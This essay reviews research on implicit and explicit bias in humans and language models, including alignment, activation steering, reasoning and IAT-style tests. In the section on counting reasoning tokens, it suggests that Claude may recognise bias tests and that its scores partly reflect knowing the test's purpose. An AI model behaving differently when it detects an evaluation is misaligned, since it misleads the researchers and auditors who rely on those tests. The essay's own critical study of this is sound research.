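The last row is the most useful for telling suppression from non-recognition. Making a prompt more clearly about Black people should improve a model's answers if the model has a norm against prejudice but isn't applying it. It shouldn't improve them if they come from a suppressed prejudice.

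### The same model with and without alignment

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had the same pretraining. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. An indirect prompt might ask the model to assign "black" and "white" to "walkman" and "grenade", using each color once. Its direct counterpart asks how much the model agrees that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant words, or words for guilt and innocence.

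| Llama 3 70B | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with the biased pairing | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect: gives "black" the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score close to 0 on the direct prompts and 50 percent on the indirect ones, because it would assign the negative word to "black" half the time. Compared with these baselines, alignment seems to have nearly eliminated the direct bias but made the indirect bias much worse.

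The increase may not be real, however. Base models are not trained to follow instructions, so this one may have answered many prompts more or less at random, which would pull its score toward 50 percent. If it answered two-thirds of the indirect prompts at random and the rest as the aligned model did, it would score about 64 percent. Its 49.6 percent on the direct prompts also looks like guessing. The aligned model clearly has a strong bias on this test, but alignment may only have made the model better at the task.

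Sun and his colleagues then replaced "black" and "white" with first names such as DeShawn and Jake. The task was as indirect as before, but the aligned model gave the negative word to the Black name only 38.5 percent of the time, a slight bias in the other direction. When they kept "black" and "white" but told the model to consider them purely as colors, it gave "black" the negative word 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as without the instruction.

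The bias disappeared on an indirect test once race was unmistakable, and the aligned model behaved as though the original prompts were about colors. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment only teaches a model to answer direct questions politely.

### How the model reads "black" and "white"

To check this, the researchers looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, that reflects the token and the text before it. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to find out what information they carry.

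The researchers first ran a word-pairing prompt and saved the activations for "black" or "white" at one layer. They then gave the model a different prompt: "What does something refer to? Choose one: race or color." They recorded how probable each answer was, replaced the activations for "something" with the saved ones, and ran the prompt again. If the saved activations represent a color, "color" should become more probable. They repeated this for every layer and calculated

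race-blind score = average rise in the probability of "color" − average rise in the probability of "race"

A positive score means that the activations point more toward color, and a negative score means that they point more toward race.

| Source of the activations | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in word pairing | .188 | -.022 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat them as colors | .189 | -.022 |
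| Black and White first names in word pairing | -.345 | -.038 |
| "Black" and "white" in direct questions | .005 | -.051 |

In the word-pairing task, the aligned model evidently represents "black" and "white" much as it does when told they are colors, but when the task uses names instead, it represents race.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the base model is more aware of race than the aligned model, since its scores lean slightly that way. But the base model's score for names, which clearly indicate race, is almost the same as its score for colors. The patching test hardly works on the base model, so the test can't show that alignment made the model lose an awareness of race.

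They found better evidence of a loss with another method, which feeds a model's activations back into it and has it describe them. On the indirect prompts, the aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 74 percent less often than the base model's did. But mentions also fell by 60 percent on the direct prompts, where the aligned 70B model showed little bias, so fewer signs of race inside a model don't always accompany more bias.

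Most of the work on internals used the aligned 8B model, which agreed with the biased statements 61.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.1 percent for the 70B model. The 8B model therefore lacks the contrast between fair direct answers and biased indirect ones that the researchers wanted to explain.

### Making the model notice race

If the aligned model is biased because it doesn't represent race, making it do so should reduce the bias. Sun and his colleagues tested this by activation steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model did the word-pairing task. The 8B model's bias fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Inserting the activations in the early layers reduced bias the most, and inserting them after layer 18 made little or no difference.

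The researchers also trained the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" refer to race. The training reduced the bias to 42.4 percent and reduced the direct bias as well. When they changed only the early layers, agreement with biased statements fell from 61.1 to 11.5 percent.

The direction of these results favors non-recognition over suppression, but both interventions affect more than recognition. Replacing a word's activations could confuse the model, which would also move its score toward 50 percent. Inserting activations from a phrase about colors instead would be a useful control. The training examples also taught more than the meaning of two words. In one, the model learns to answer a question about black and white in the workplace by describing unequal treatment of Black and White employees. Examples like that could teach a model to watch for discrimination as well as to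 recognize race.

### Hidden prejudice or an unapplied norm

In Patricia Devine's theory, encountering a member of a group brings a stereotype to mind, and the person then has to override it. The aligned Llama model does nearly the reverse, assigning the negative words to "black" when it seems to represent no group and mostly stopping when a name makes the group clear. This looks more like a failure to apply a learned norm than a hidden prejudice against Black people.

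If the model represents only colors, its answer may not be an evaluation of Black people. Sun and colleagues call an answer biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever produced it. This definition makes sense for protecting users, since a reader who sees "black" next to "guilty" can't inspect the model's activations. But it doesn't show what attitude, if any, the model has.

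This failure to recognize a group can't explain every indirect bias. Few other groups share their name with a color, and a model that gives the wedding workshop to Julia must have recognized Julia as a woman's name. It may still fail to treat the division of workshops as a question of fairness. A model can therefore fail to apply a norm because it doesn't recognize the group or because it doesn't recognize that the norm covers the situation. The dialect penalty that Hofmann found, which persisted after training on human feedback, could involve either failure.

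### Training a model not to assume gender

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, tested for suppression more directly. They had three models continue sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and counted how often the continuation made the friend a woman or a man:

bias = (female continuations − male continuations) / all continuations

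They then trained the models on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score for "electrician" went from -.90 (almost always male) to -.17.

To see what had changed inside, they averaged the differences between the activations for pairs such as "woman" and "man". This gave them a gender direction, and they measured where each job lay along it. Before the training, "nurse" and "librarian" lay toward the female end and "electrician" and "programmer" toward the male end. Afterward the jobs were closer together, but still more spread out than would be likely along a random direction. The training seems to have removed part of the association and suppressed much of the rest.

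The researchers also erased the gender direction from the original model's activations. A score for how much the jobs differed in gender fell from .44 to .08, about as much as it did with the extra training. They take this as evidence that the model uses the association when it writes. But erasing the direction may also leave the model unable to represent anyone as a woman or a man, which could make its output more neutral regardless of what it associates with nursing.

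The associations that remained after training may also be useful knowledge, since a model can represent that most nurses are women without treating a particular nurse as a woman by default.

The extra training generalized unevenly. For Llama, it cut the bias in short reading exercises for English learners from .28 to .08 but didn't reduce it in bedtime stories. Both kinds of prompt named the job, so the difference didn't come from one giving a clearer hint about nurses. The model had apparently learned to be neutral only in some kinds of writing, much as a person might follow a norm at work without thinking to apply it at home.

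This study isolates the effect of its training better than a comparison of two companies' models would, because the researchers knew exactly what training they had added. But the models' developers had already aligned all three, so the "before" measurements don't describe base models.

Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B with an older model, BERT, on seven stereotypes about women. Of the three models, the chat version had internal associations that matched its output most closely, with a correlation of .55. If alignment mainly stopped a model from expressing its associations, we would expect a weaker match in the chat version than in the base version.

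### A female signal that fades

A model's output can also differ from its internal associations without alignment training. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) gave more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible to four models that accept images. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When forced to guess the gender, all four usually answered "male", even for jobs held mostly by women. They called hairdressers male 88 to 97 percent of the time, though 92 percent of American hairdressers are women.

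The researchers then checked whether the activations for each part of a picture were closer to words like "mother" or words like "father". For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the activations were closer to the female words in the middle layers, but this difference shrank or disappeared before the model answered. For firefighters and construction workers, the activations stayed closer to the male words through the last layers.

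Alignment training amplified this pattern, which looks like a model hiding what it has worked out, but can't have created it. The researchers found a milder form of the same pattern when they ran the analysis on the base version of one model, Qwen2-VL. Both the output and the internal representation are biased, but in different ways. "Female" is the stereotyped guess for a hairdresser, while "male" reflects the assumption that an unknown person is a man.

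To test whether the female signal affects the answer, the researchers steered the model with a direction calculated from pictures of women and men. This changed male guesses to female ones, while a random direction of the same size, which was a good control, did not. When they erased a gender direction at one middle layer, the share of nurses that the model called female fell from 65 to 30 percent, although this test used only 20 pictures per job.

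### Equal decisions with different internals

A model can also make equal decisions about applicants while representing them differently. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans.

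Gemma approved 27.27 percent of the applications with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. It made different decisions in only 22 pairs, favoring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. It approved applicants with high credit scores more often, so the equal treatment didn't come from ignoring what was in the applications.

Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the activations for each White-named application from those for its Black-named twin and averaged the results. The size of the average difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as a signal about race that the model amplifies and then suppresses.

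The growth in the difference is less dramatic because a model's activations can also grow from layer to layer. The difference was only about 1 percent of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46. Models of this type also usually rescale their activations at the end, which could account for much of the final drop.

A difference between groups isn't a prejudice either. Anyone who reads "Lakisha" and "Emily" may notice that the names suggest different backgrounds, and still approve both loans. To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added it to the activations for individual applications:

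new activations = original activations + strength × average difference

They tried strengths up to 40 on 100 pairs of applications. Pushing the 32 approved White-named applications toward the Black average in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into denials at the highest strength. Pushing Black-named applications toward the White average had much less effect, and neither push turned many denials into approvals.

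### Whether steering reveals a bias or creates one

If the average difference is about 1 percent of the size of the activations, adding 40 times that difference changes them by about 40 percent. In the original applications, the difference has a strength of 1, and the decisions were equal. The experiment shows what Gemma would do if names made 40 times as much difference inside it as they do. A model may behave strangely under so large a change. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, steering often made the model stop giving a clear approval or denial.

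Tripathy and Buckmann ran placebo tests in which they steered with the average difference between two sets of White names, or two sets of Black names. These placebos flipped far fewer decisions, so ordinary variation between names doesn't explain the main result.

But the placebo differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by 40 gave a weaker push. A fairer placebo would be the same size as the difference between Black and White names, like the random direction in the study of pictures. The same problem affects another test, in which the researchers inserted differences from late layers into layer 24 and found that they worked better than layer 24's own. The late-layer differences are much larger, so multiplying them by the same number gives a stronger push.

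Comparing the two directions gives better evidence. A push toward the White average is as large as one toward the Black average, yet it overturned few approvals. So in Gemma, the denials depend on the direction of the push and not only on its size. We would expect this if the model linked Black names with credit risk, but a real link should also have turned some denials of Black applicants into approvals when the push was toward the White average.

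In Qwen 2.5 14B, approvals were also equal by race and the internal difference also grew, but the asymmetry was reversed. Steering affected the Black-named applications most, and it worked in later layers. The reversal makes it more likely that the asymmetry depends on details of how each model processes an application. If both models had absorbed the same prejudice from similar web text, we would expect steering to affect them in the same way.

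The mortgage study also can't show that alignment suppressed anything. In this test, the base version of Gemma approved every application regardless of credit risk, so the researchers had no sensible pre-alignment decisions for comparison. They acknowledge that the role of alignment training is unclear. Their results show that a model can make equal decisions while representing something that Black or White names have in common.

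### Larger models and later generations

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of model size as well as alignment. In their indirect test, a model fills two blanks, one linked to an attribute such as "career" and the other to an attribute such as "family". It chooses from ten words, five for each group, and the answer counts as stereotyped only if both choices fit the stereotype. In the direct test, they ask the model whether it agrees with the stereotype.

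A model can show little bias on direct tests and strong bias on indirect ones before any alignment training. Among base versions of Llama, larger models trained on more text were more biased on the indirect test and less biased on the direct one. The largest, with 405 billion weights, gave stereotyped answers about 72 percent of the time on the indirect test and 3 percent on the direct one.

The aligned version of the same model doesn't fit the idea of a cover either. It scored 68 percent on the indirect test and 21 percent on the direct one, averaged over the six stereotypes that Zhao and colleagues tested. It agreed with stereotypes more often than the base model did, especially about which jobs men and women do. The base model may have given neutral answers for reasons unrelated to fairness, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that alignment always improves what a model says.

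The researchers also aligned base models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights themselves, training them on pairs of better and worse answers and testing them after every 100 steps. The direct bias fell almost to zero, while the indirect bias stayed about the same. This is the cleanest comparison of a base model with its aligned version, and it favors suppression or non-recognition over removal as the explanation.

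Its main weakness is the scoring. A model that picks two of the ten words at random will match the stereotype

5/10 × 5/9 = .28

of the time, and one that always picks a word from each group will match it half the time. Zhao and colleagues found less indirect bias in smaller models, so these two may have started close to chance, with little bias for the training to remove. The same problem affects race. The six large aligned models scored between .27 and .46 on racial stereotypes, which may not be a bias at all. Their scores on jobs, from .73 to 1.00, clearly are.

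In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) compared 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, using 450,000 continuations of phrases such as "Women can" and "Men can". Sexual violence was a common topic in the early models' continuations, especially those about women, but was gone by GPT-4. Wyer and her colleagues argue that discrimination then took subtler forms that standard tests for toxic language miss, a shift they call harm laundering.

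Their main example is breast cancer, which GPT-5 mentioned in 701 of 10,000 continuations about men and in none about women. They describe this as an erasure of women's health, but a more innocent explanation is that the fact is news to many readers only when it is about men. People who reviewed a sample of these texts about men found none demeaning or stereotyped.

Much of the subtle sexism also disappeared, judging by texts that a sexism detector had flagged but a toxicity detector had passed. The same reviewers agreed that 77 percent of these texts from GPT-2 and 69 percent from GPT-3 were demeaning or stereotyped, compared with none from GPT-4 and 8 percent from GPT-5 without extra instructions.

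Even if harm changed form, the study couldn't show that alignment training caused it. Later models also differ in size, training text and the filters that OpenAI puts around them. GPT-5 refused 11.5 percent of the prompts about women and only 0.6 percent of those about men, which changed the sample. Wyer and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that they can't tell removal from suppression from their evidence. The closest they come to a test is a comparison of two versions of GPT-3, only one of which was trained on human feedback. The gap in how negatively the texts portrayed women and men was 77 percent smaller in the version trained on human feedback.

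### The claim that alignment leaves bias intact

Mahzarin Banaji now applies the layered picture of attitudes to language models. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that alignment training teaches a model to give the unbiased answer but leaves intact a biased association, which then drives the model's decisions. The paper says that people who sincerely reject prejudice show the same pattern. Its main evidence comes from Bai's word associations, Zhao's tests and Hofmann's work on dialect.

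Biased associations often survive alignment, but they are sometimes weaker afterward. In Bouchouchi's study, the association between jobs and gender weakened both inside the model and in what it wrote. The aligned Llama 3 70B slightly favored Black names on an indirect test, and training on human feedback seems to have made GPT-3's portrayal of women and men more equal. How much of a bias survives appears to depend on what the training examples cover and on whether the model treats a new prompt as similar to them.

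The claim that these associations drive decisions has less support. It fits the penalties for African American English, but not the results of most of the recent audits that varied only names or pronouns, or Gemma's equal treatment of mortgage applicants. Some models may have a bias that appears only when the training fails, but showing this requires finding the bias in a realistic situation, and steering at 40 times the normal strength isn't realistic.

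The largest Llama base model already had a wide gap between direct and indirect tests, and Qwen2-VL's female signal also faded in its base version. In these cases the disagreement came from pretraining, so later alignment training can't have caused it. This doesn't fit the comparison with people, which also assumes that the fair answers came later and cover something older.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji ask AI companies to give outside researchers copies of models from successive stages of training. These copies would help settle the disagreement. Researchers could test each one with the same word lists, names and passages in dialect to see at which stage each bias appeared, weakened or changed direction. They could then make the group more obvious and check whether the bias grew or shrank, to distinguish suppression from non-recognition.

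## What deliberation changes

A bias that survives a good upbringing or alignment training may still disappear when the person or model stops to think. Dual-process accounts predict that people follow their implicit attitudes when they act without thinking, and move toward their stated attitudes when they have a reason and enough time to think. Researchers can now run a similar test on language models, because some can write out their reasoning before they answer.

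### What people say and how they behave

*Implicit and Explicit Prejudice and Interracial Interaction* (Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner, 2002) looked for the effects of implicit and explicit attitudes in a single conversation. At the start of the semester, forty White students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes toward Black people. Later they did a priming task in which a drawing of a Black or White face flashed for 22.5 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. They then decided whether a word such as "kind" or "cruel" could describe a person. Students counted as implicitly prejudiced if they responded faster to bad words after Black faces and to good words after White ones.

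Each student then talked about dating for three minutes with a Black partner and three minutes with a White partner, both working for the researchers. Raters judged the friendliness of the student's words and nonverbal behavior separately. The table shows how strongly each of the two measures of prejudice correlated with being friendlier to the White partner.

| Friendlier to the White partner, judged by | Questionnaire | Priming task |
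|---|---|---|
| What the student said | .40 | .04 |
| The student's nonverbal behavior | .02 | .41 |
| The student's own impression | .33 | .05 |
| The partners' impressions | -.14 | .40 |

If Ruth, the hiring manager, is like these students, she could choose friendly words for a Black applicant and remember the interview as warm, while he leaves thinking she disliked him.

Dual-process theories predict this pattern, but 40 students are too few to establish it. The correlation of .41 could plausibly be anywhere from .11 to .64. A standard test of whether .41 differs from .04 gives p = .08, and the same test on .40 and .02 gives p = .07. Neither difference is significant by itself, although finding both in the predicted direction is more convincing than finding one.

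Dovidio and colleagues also compared two kinds of behavior instead of varying how much control people had. They acknowledge that there is no established way to sort deliberate from spontaneous behavior. People can learn to make eye contact, and in conversation they often say things they didn't plan to.

A stronger test keeps the behavior the same and changes people's ability to control it. *Implicit and Explicit Attitudes and Interracial Interaction* (Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues, 2008) reports such a test with Italians who talked to an African interviewer. A review, *When and why do implicit measures predict behaviour?* (Friese, Hofmann and Schmitt, 2008), presents evidence that opportunity and motivation affect how well implicit measures predict behavior.

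Lee and Lai (2025) report in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* that people generally make more stereotypical errors when researchers limit their time. Implicit attitudes may have more influence when people have less time to control them, but people may also just make more errors of every kind. Axt and Lai point out in *Reducing Discrimination* that discrimination depends both on how many errors people make and on how one-sided those errors are. Suppose that Ruth makes 20 mistakes when she screens applications carefully, 12 in favor of White applicants and 8 in favor of Black ones. In a hurry she makes 40 mistakes, which divide 24 to 16. The advantage for White applicants has doubled from 4 mistakes to 8, but 60 percent of her mistakes favor them in both cases. Hurrying has made her less accurate without increasing the influence of her implicit attitude on her mistakes.

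### Whether control matters across many studies

In the meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues, implicit measures predicted controllable and uncontrollable behavior about equally well. For explicit measures, the predicted correlation with behavior rose from .01 near the uncontrollable end of the scale to .16 near the controllable end.

When people can control their behavior, their stated views seem to influence it more, but their implicit attitudes don't influence it any less. Some studies even found high correlations between IAT scores and behavior that people have plenty of time to think about, such as voting or planning to enroll in mathematics classes.

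One possible reason is that implicit attitudes influence what people come to believe, which then guides their behavior. As this explanation predicts, Kurdi and colleagues found that implicit measures predicted behavior better in studies where implicit and explicit measures agreed more.

The comparison could also have missed a modest effect of control. Coders had to judge how controllable each behavior was from a description of the study, and half the samples had 40 people or fewer. The researchers estimated that they had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect the size of a .13 correlation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. But *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior*, which covered many more studies and also tested conscious control, found few systematic differences too.

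Dai and Albarracin (2022) suggest a narrower claim that may fit both sets of results. They accept that implicit measures predict judgments that people lack the motivation and ability to control, but see no convincing evidence of a strong correlation with overt behavior. This is a problem for the usual defense of the IAT, that its scores predict behavior only under the right conditions. Gawronski, for example, reasonably says there is no basis for expecting a strong relationship under all conditions, but the condition that dual-process theories emphasize most has made little difference in the largest reviews.

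### Turning on a model's reasoning

An ordinary language model begins its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first works through the problem in writing. The tokens it produces in this step are called reasoning tokens. Some models let users turn reasoning on or off, so researchers can give the same model the same prompt with and without it.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Molly Apsel and Michael Jones compared models' implicit bias with and without reasoning. They used the Word Association Test, on which 1 is fully stereotyped and 0 is neutral, with the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in Bai's study. They ran each test 50 times per model in each condition. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from .589 to .181 when it reasoned, and GPT's fell from .413 to .130. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed (.519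 to .491), and neither did Llama 3.3 70B (.462 to .461).

Only the Claude and Gemini results compare the same model with reasoning on and off. For GPT, the researchers compared GPT-4.1, which doesn't have built-in reasoning, with o3, which does. These models differ in other ways, including their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The GPT averages also differ from those calculated from the topic scores in the paper's appendix (.59 and .19), but the score falls by about two-thirds either way.

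Llama may not have reasoned. Its prompt contained instructions to think step by step but also not to include any additional text. On six of the 15 topics, its average scores with and without "reasoning" were identical to three decimal places. This result is therefore little evidence of what reasoning does.

The scores for individual topics show a less orderly pattern than the averages do:

| Topic | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
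|---|---|---|---|
| Race and guilt | 1.00 → .09 | .98 → .16 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Gender and career | .99 → .23 | 1.00 → .03 | .81 → .69 |
| Skin tone | 1.00 → .97 | 1.00 → 1.00 | .98 → 1.00 |
| Age | .47 → .75 | .90 → .89 | .87 → .10 |
| Weight | -.22 → .19 | -.13 → -.72 | -.39 → -.33 |

Gemini's reasoning nearly eliminated its bias about age, but its average on the other 14 topics rose slightly. GPT's bias about age was higher in the reasoning model. On weight, Claude moved far past neutral and assigned most of the pleasant words to "fat". Because negative scores offset positive ones, this lowered Claude's average and made it look less biased. If we ignore the direction of the bias on each topic, Claude's average still falls by about half, from .61 to .32.

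Apsel and Jones suggest that the skin tone results hardly changed because "light" and "dark" have ordinary meanings, whereas a list about guilt and innocence makes the racial meaning of "black" and "white" hard to miss. This fits the non-recognition explanation, since reasoning may give a model a chance to notice that the prompt is about race. But the results would look the same if the model first arrived at a stereotyped list and then suppressed it. Examining the text of the models' reasoning might have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers didn't do this.

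### Associations that reasoning leaves alone

Reasoning might also disrupt learned associations in general. People are good at judging whether a string of letters follows a pattern they have absorbed from examples, but they get worse when they have to explain their reasoning. Language models also do worse on such tasks when they reason first. If stereotypes come from the same kind of learning, reasoning should weaken them too.

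To test this, Apsel and Jones repeated the experiment with the neutral words that Hauser and Schwarz had studied. Models paired words like "joy" and "greed" with either a word that usually appears near positive words, such as "restore", or one that usually appears near negative words, such as "cause". Without reasoning, the models as a group chose the word with the matching association more often than chance. Reasoning didn't significantly change this for any model, though the scores for GPT and Claude rose slightly.

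The most likely explanation is that reasoning makes some models apply norms they learned in training. Developers teach models not to link Black people with guilt, but nobody teaches them that linking "restore" with joy is unfair, so reasoning gives them no grounds to change that link.

The comparison with people is less exact than it seems. When asked directly, neither people nor the models rated one set of words as significantly more pleasant than the other. But each set had only four words, so the test could easily have missed a real difference in the models' ratings. If a model would directly rate "restore" as more pleasant than "cause", it has no neutral attitude for reasoning to move its answers toward.

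### Counting reasoning tokens

Lee and Lai use reasoning to measure bias rather than to reduce it. They count the tokens a model writes before it answers, as a counterpart to the IAT's response times.

Each prompt gives the model lists of men's names, women's names, career words and family words. It then states a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", and asks for the category of one name, such as Steve. The other condition reverses the rule, so the correct answer for Steve is "family". In the researchers' example, the model used 64 reasoning tokens under the stereotyped rule and 192 under the reversed one.

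The study covered five models and ten topics, with 20 wordings of each question. OpenAI's o3-mini used significantly more tokens under the reversed rule on nine topics, and 53 percent more on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so on eight topics, though its differences were smaller. Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, showed the same general pattern.

Like Cohen and Kincaid's task, this one has correct answers, so a model can't get a high score by guessing that the user wants a stereotype. The extra tokens show that reversing a familiar pairing changes how the model works through a very simple task.

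Differences in reasoning length don't show why a model writes more for some pairings. It might check an unusual instruction twice, comment that the pairing is odd, or consider whether it should answer. All five models also wrote more when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, which nobody would call prejudice. Lee and Lai analyzed the themes in the reasoning they could read and found that they didn't readily explain the gap. OpenAI doesn't release o3-mini's reasoning, so outsiders can't inspect the text with the largest differences.

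Tokens are also an odd substitute for reaction times. The IAT's time pressure leaves people little chance to deliberate, but the models were under no such pressure, and their reasoning tokens are the deliberation itself. A delay of 150 milliseconds suggests that something interfered with a person's quick response, while 128 extra tokens may be several sentences of careful reasoning. Lee and Lai suggest repeating the test with a much lower token limit, which would at least put the models under some pressure.

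A simple reading of the gap can be misleading. On gender and race, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more under the stereotyped rule than under the reversed one. It seems more likely that Claude hesitated to apply a stereotype than that it associates women with careers and men with families, which would be the usual IAT interpretation. The researchers excluded refusals from the main analysis, but 84 percent of Claude's refusals came under the stereotyped rule, while 85 percent of o3-mini's came under the reversed rule.

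Caution doesn't fully explain Claude's results either. Its reasoning mentioned the IAT by name 1,672 times, and about three-quarters of these mentions came under the reversed rule, where it generally wrote less on these topics. If Claude Opus 4.1 also recognizes bias tests when reasoning is turned on, some of the drop in its word-association scores may come from knowing what the test is for. In that case, we couldn't assume reasoning would make it equally fair when it reads real job applications.

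### When reasoning makes bias worse

Reasoning can also lead a model to a stereotype. In *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?*, Wu, Nian and colleagues studied models' reasoning on the benchmark that includes the story of the two men in the park. When asked which man has trouble remembering things, a model might write that memory often declines with age and then name the old man, although the story doesn't contain the answer. Wu and colleagues found that stereotyped reasoning steps tended to accompany wrong answers and often led models to express a stereotype.

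A correlation between biased steps and biased answers doesn't prove that the steps cause the answers. The same tendency could produce both, and the model might have named the old man without any reasoning. But Apsel and Jones cite an earlier study by Omar Shaikh and colleagues as evidence that reasoning can increase bias on direct tests.

Reasoning had the opposite effect in an experiment by Masahiro Kaneko and colleagues, which Apsel and Jones describe. Models had to count the feminine or masculine words in a list that also contained words linked to one gender only by stereotype. They were less likely to count the stereotyped words as gendered when they worked step by step.

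These results may differ because a model can find the right answer in the counting task by checking each word, while the story about the park doesn't contain the answer. A model that keeps looking for one in the story may fill the gap with a stereotype. Reasoning should help in that case only if it leads the model to notice that the information is missing. An employer's choice between two applicants with different strengths is often closer to the park story, since their files may not show who is better.

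### One set of weights

It is tempting to treat a model's immediate answer as its implicit attitude and its reasoned answer as its explicit one. But when a user turns reasoning on in a model like Claude Opus 4.1, the same weights produce both answers. If P stands for the probabilities those weights assign, then without reasoning the model draws its answer from

P(answer | prompt)

and with reasoning it draws its answer from

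P(answer | prompt, reasoning)

after drawing the reasoning itself from P(reasoning | prompt). The only difference is the text that the model has in front of it when it answers.

A model's immediate and reasoned answers come from the same weights, but that alone doesn't rule out comparing them to the two processes in dual-process theories, since two processes in a person could also share one brain. The more serious difficulty is that the model's two ways of answering don't differ in the way those theories describe. In Devine's theory, for instance, the egalitarian response is the slow one, but an aligned model can reject a prejudiced statement in its first few words, without any reasoning, because training has shaped its immediate answers too. The model also writes its reasoning one token at a time, by the same process that produces its immediate answers, so a stereotype can enter at any step.

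Turning off a model's reasoning is different from hurrying a person. A hurried person may know she should reconsider but run out of time, while a model without reasoning tokens isn't rushed or distracted but has less text to build on. Even this limit depends on the task, since a model that pairs 14 words can take its earlier pairings into account as it writes the later ones.

Of the psychological theories, Fazio's comes closest to explaining the effect of reasoning. Reasoning gives a model an opportunity to correct a single attitude, and alignment training may provide something like a motive to do so. But Fazio's theory doesn't explain why Gemini's reasoning corrected its bias about age and left its bias about race and guilt unchanged. To explain that, researchers would need to know what Gemini's training taught it about each group and whether its reasoning mentioned those groups.

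## Which attitude counts as what a person or model values

Ruth, the hiring manager, might choose one applicant in two minutes and the other after an hour's thought. Knowing this wouldn't tell us which choice shows what she values. Many people would trust the hurried one, for reasons that go roughly like this:

1. What escapes a person's control reveals what she values.
2. Indirect measures capture what escapes her control.
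3. So indirect measures reveal what she values.

Fazio's theory can be used to support this argument because it treats the automatic reaction as the attitude and anything people do afterward as correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) says that, on his theory, we might think of automatically activated attitudes as a person's "true" attitudes.

### What escapes control

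Indirect measures reflect both what people can control and what they can't. Sherman and Klein pointed out that an IAT score depends partly on how well a person overrides her associations, which is a form of control.

A loss of control most convincingly reveals what somebody values when they have something to hide. If a host says she is delighted to see a guest but looks disappointed when she opens the door, we trust her expression. But people also use control to act on their values. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish he didn't want it. If he gives in one night when he is tired, this shows that he still craves cigarettes, but it doesn't show that he values smoking more than his health.

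Some uncontrolled reactions don't fit the situation. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) describes visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway thousands of feet above the canyon floor. People who walk to the middle believe that it will hold them, yet they tremble. Their fear reflects that they value staying alive, but it doesn't mean they think the glass is unsafe.

We therefore have to interpret a reaction before we can say what value, if any, it expresses. A 150-millisecond delay in a sorting task gives us very little to interpret. Ruth's delay could come from dislike, from a stereotype she knows but rejects, or from worry about looking prejudiced.

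### What Juliet believes

Philosophers often discuss a person whose bias is much easier to see. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, imagines Juliet, a White philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She is convinced that the races are equally intelligent and sincerely argues for this view. But on the first day of each term, the Black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a Black student, and her bias affects her grading. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to believe that a Black applicant is intelligent. She may know this about herself and try to interpret Black students' comments generously, but she sometimes ends up condescending to them.

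What we conclude about Juliet applies to Ruth only if Ruth behaves like Juliet outside the test. We can't assume that she does, because IAT scores predict discrimination too weakly. Schwitzgebel says that a biased IAT score might not be enough to call someone racist in the way that Juliet seems to be, although it might cast doubt on how deep that person's egalitarianism goes.

Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. On his account, a belief is a cluster of dispositions to say, conclude, feel and do certain things, and Juliet has only some of those that go with believing in equality. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after it has printed something. He could tell his son that it is stable enough for games on a plane, but he should tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. Likewise,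 we can say that Juliet believes in equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, but we can fairly say that she doesn't if a Black student wants to know whether to take her class. Machery's view of attitudes as traits allows for similar cases.

This answer tells the student more than a yes or no would. It also has a moral purpose, because Schwitzgebel worries that if we equate people's beliefs with what they sincerely say, we will too easily think of ourselves as free of racism. If he had to choose, he would say that Juliet has the racist belief, because it fits her daily behavior better.

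Gendler would say that Juliet believes in equality but has a contrary "alief", her term for a state that links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the Skywalk, the alief is roughly "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" A belief should change when a person learns that it is false, whereas an alief depends on associations from past experience.

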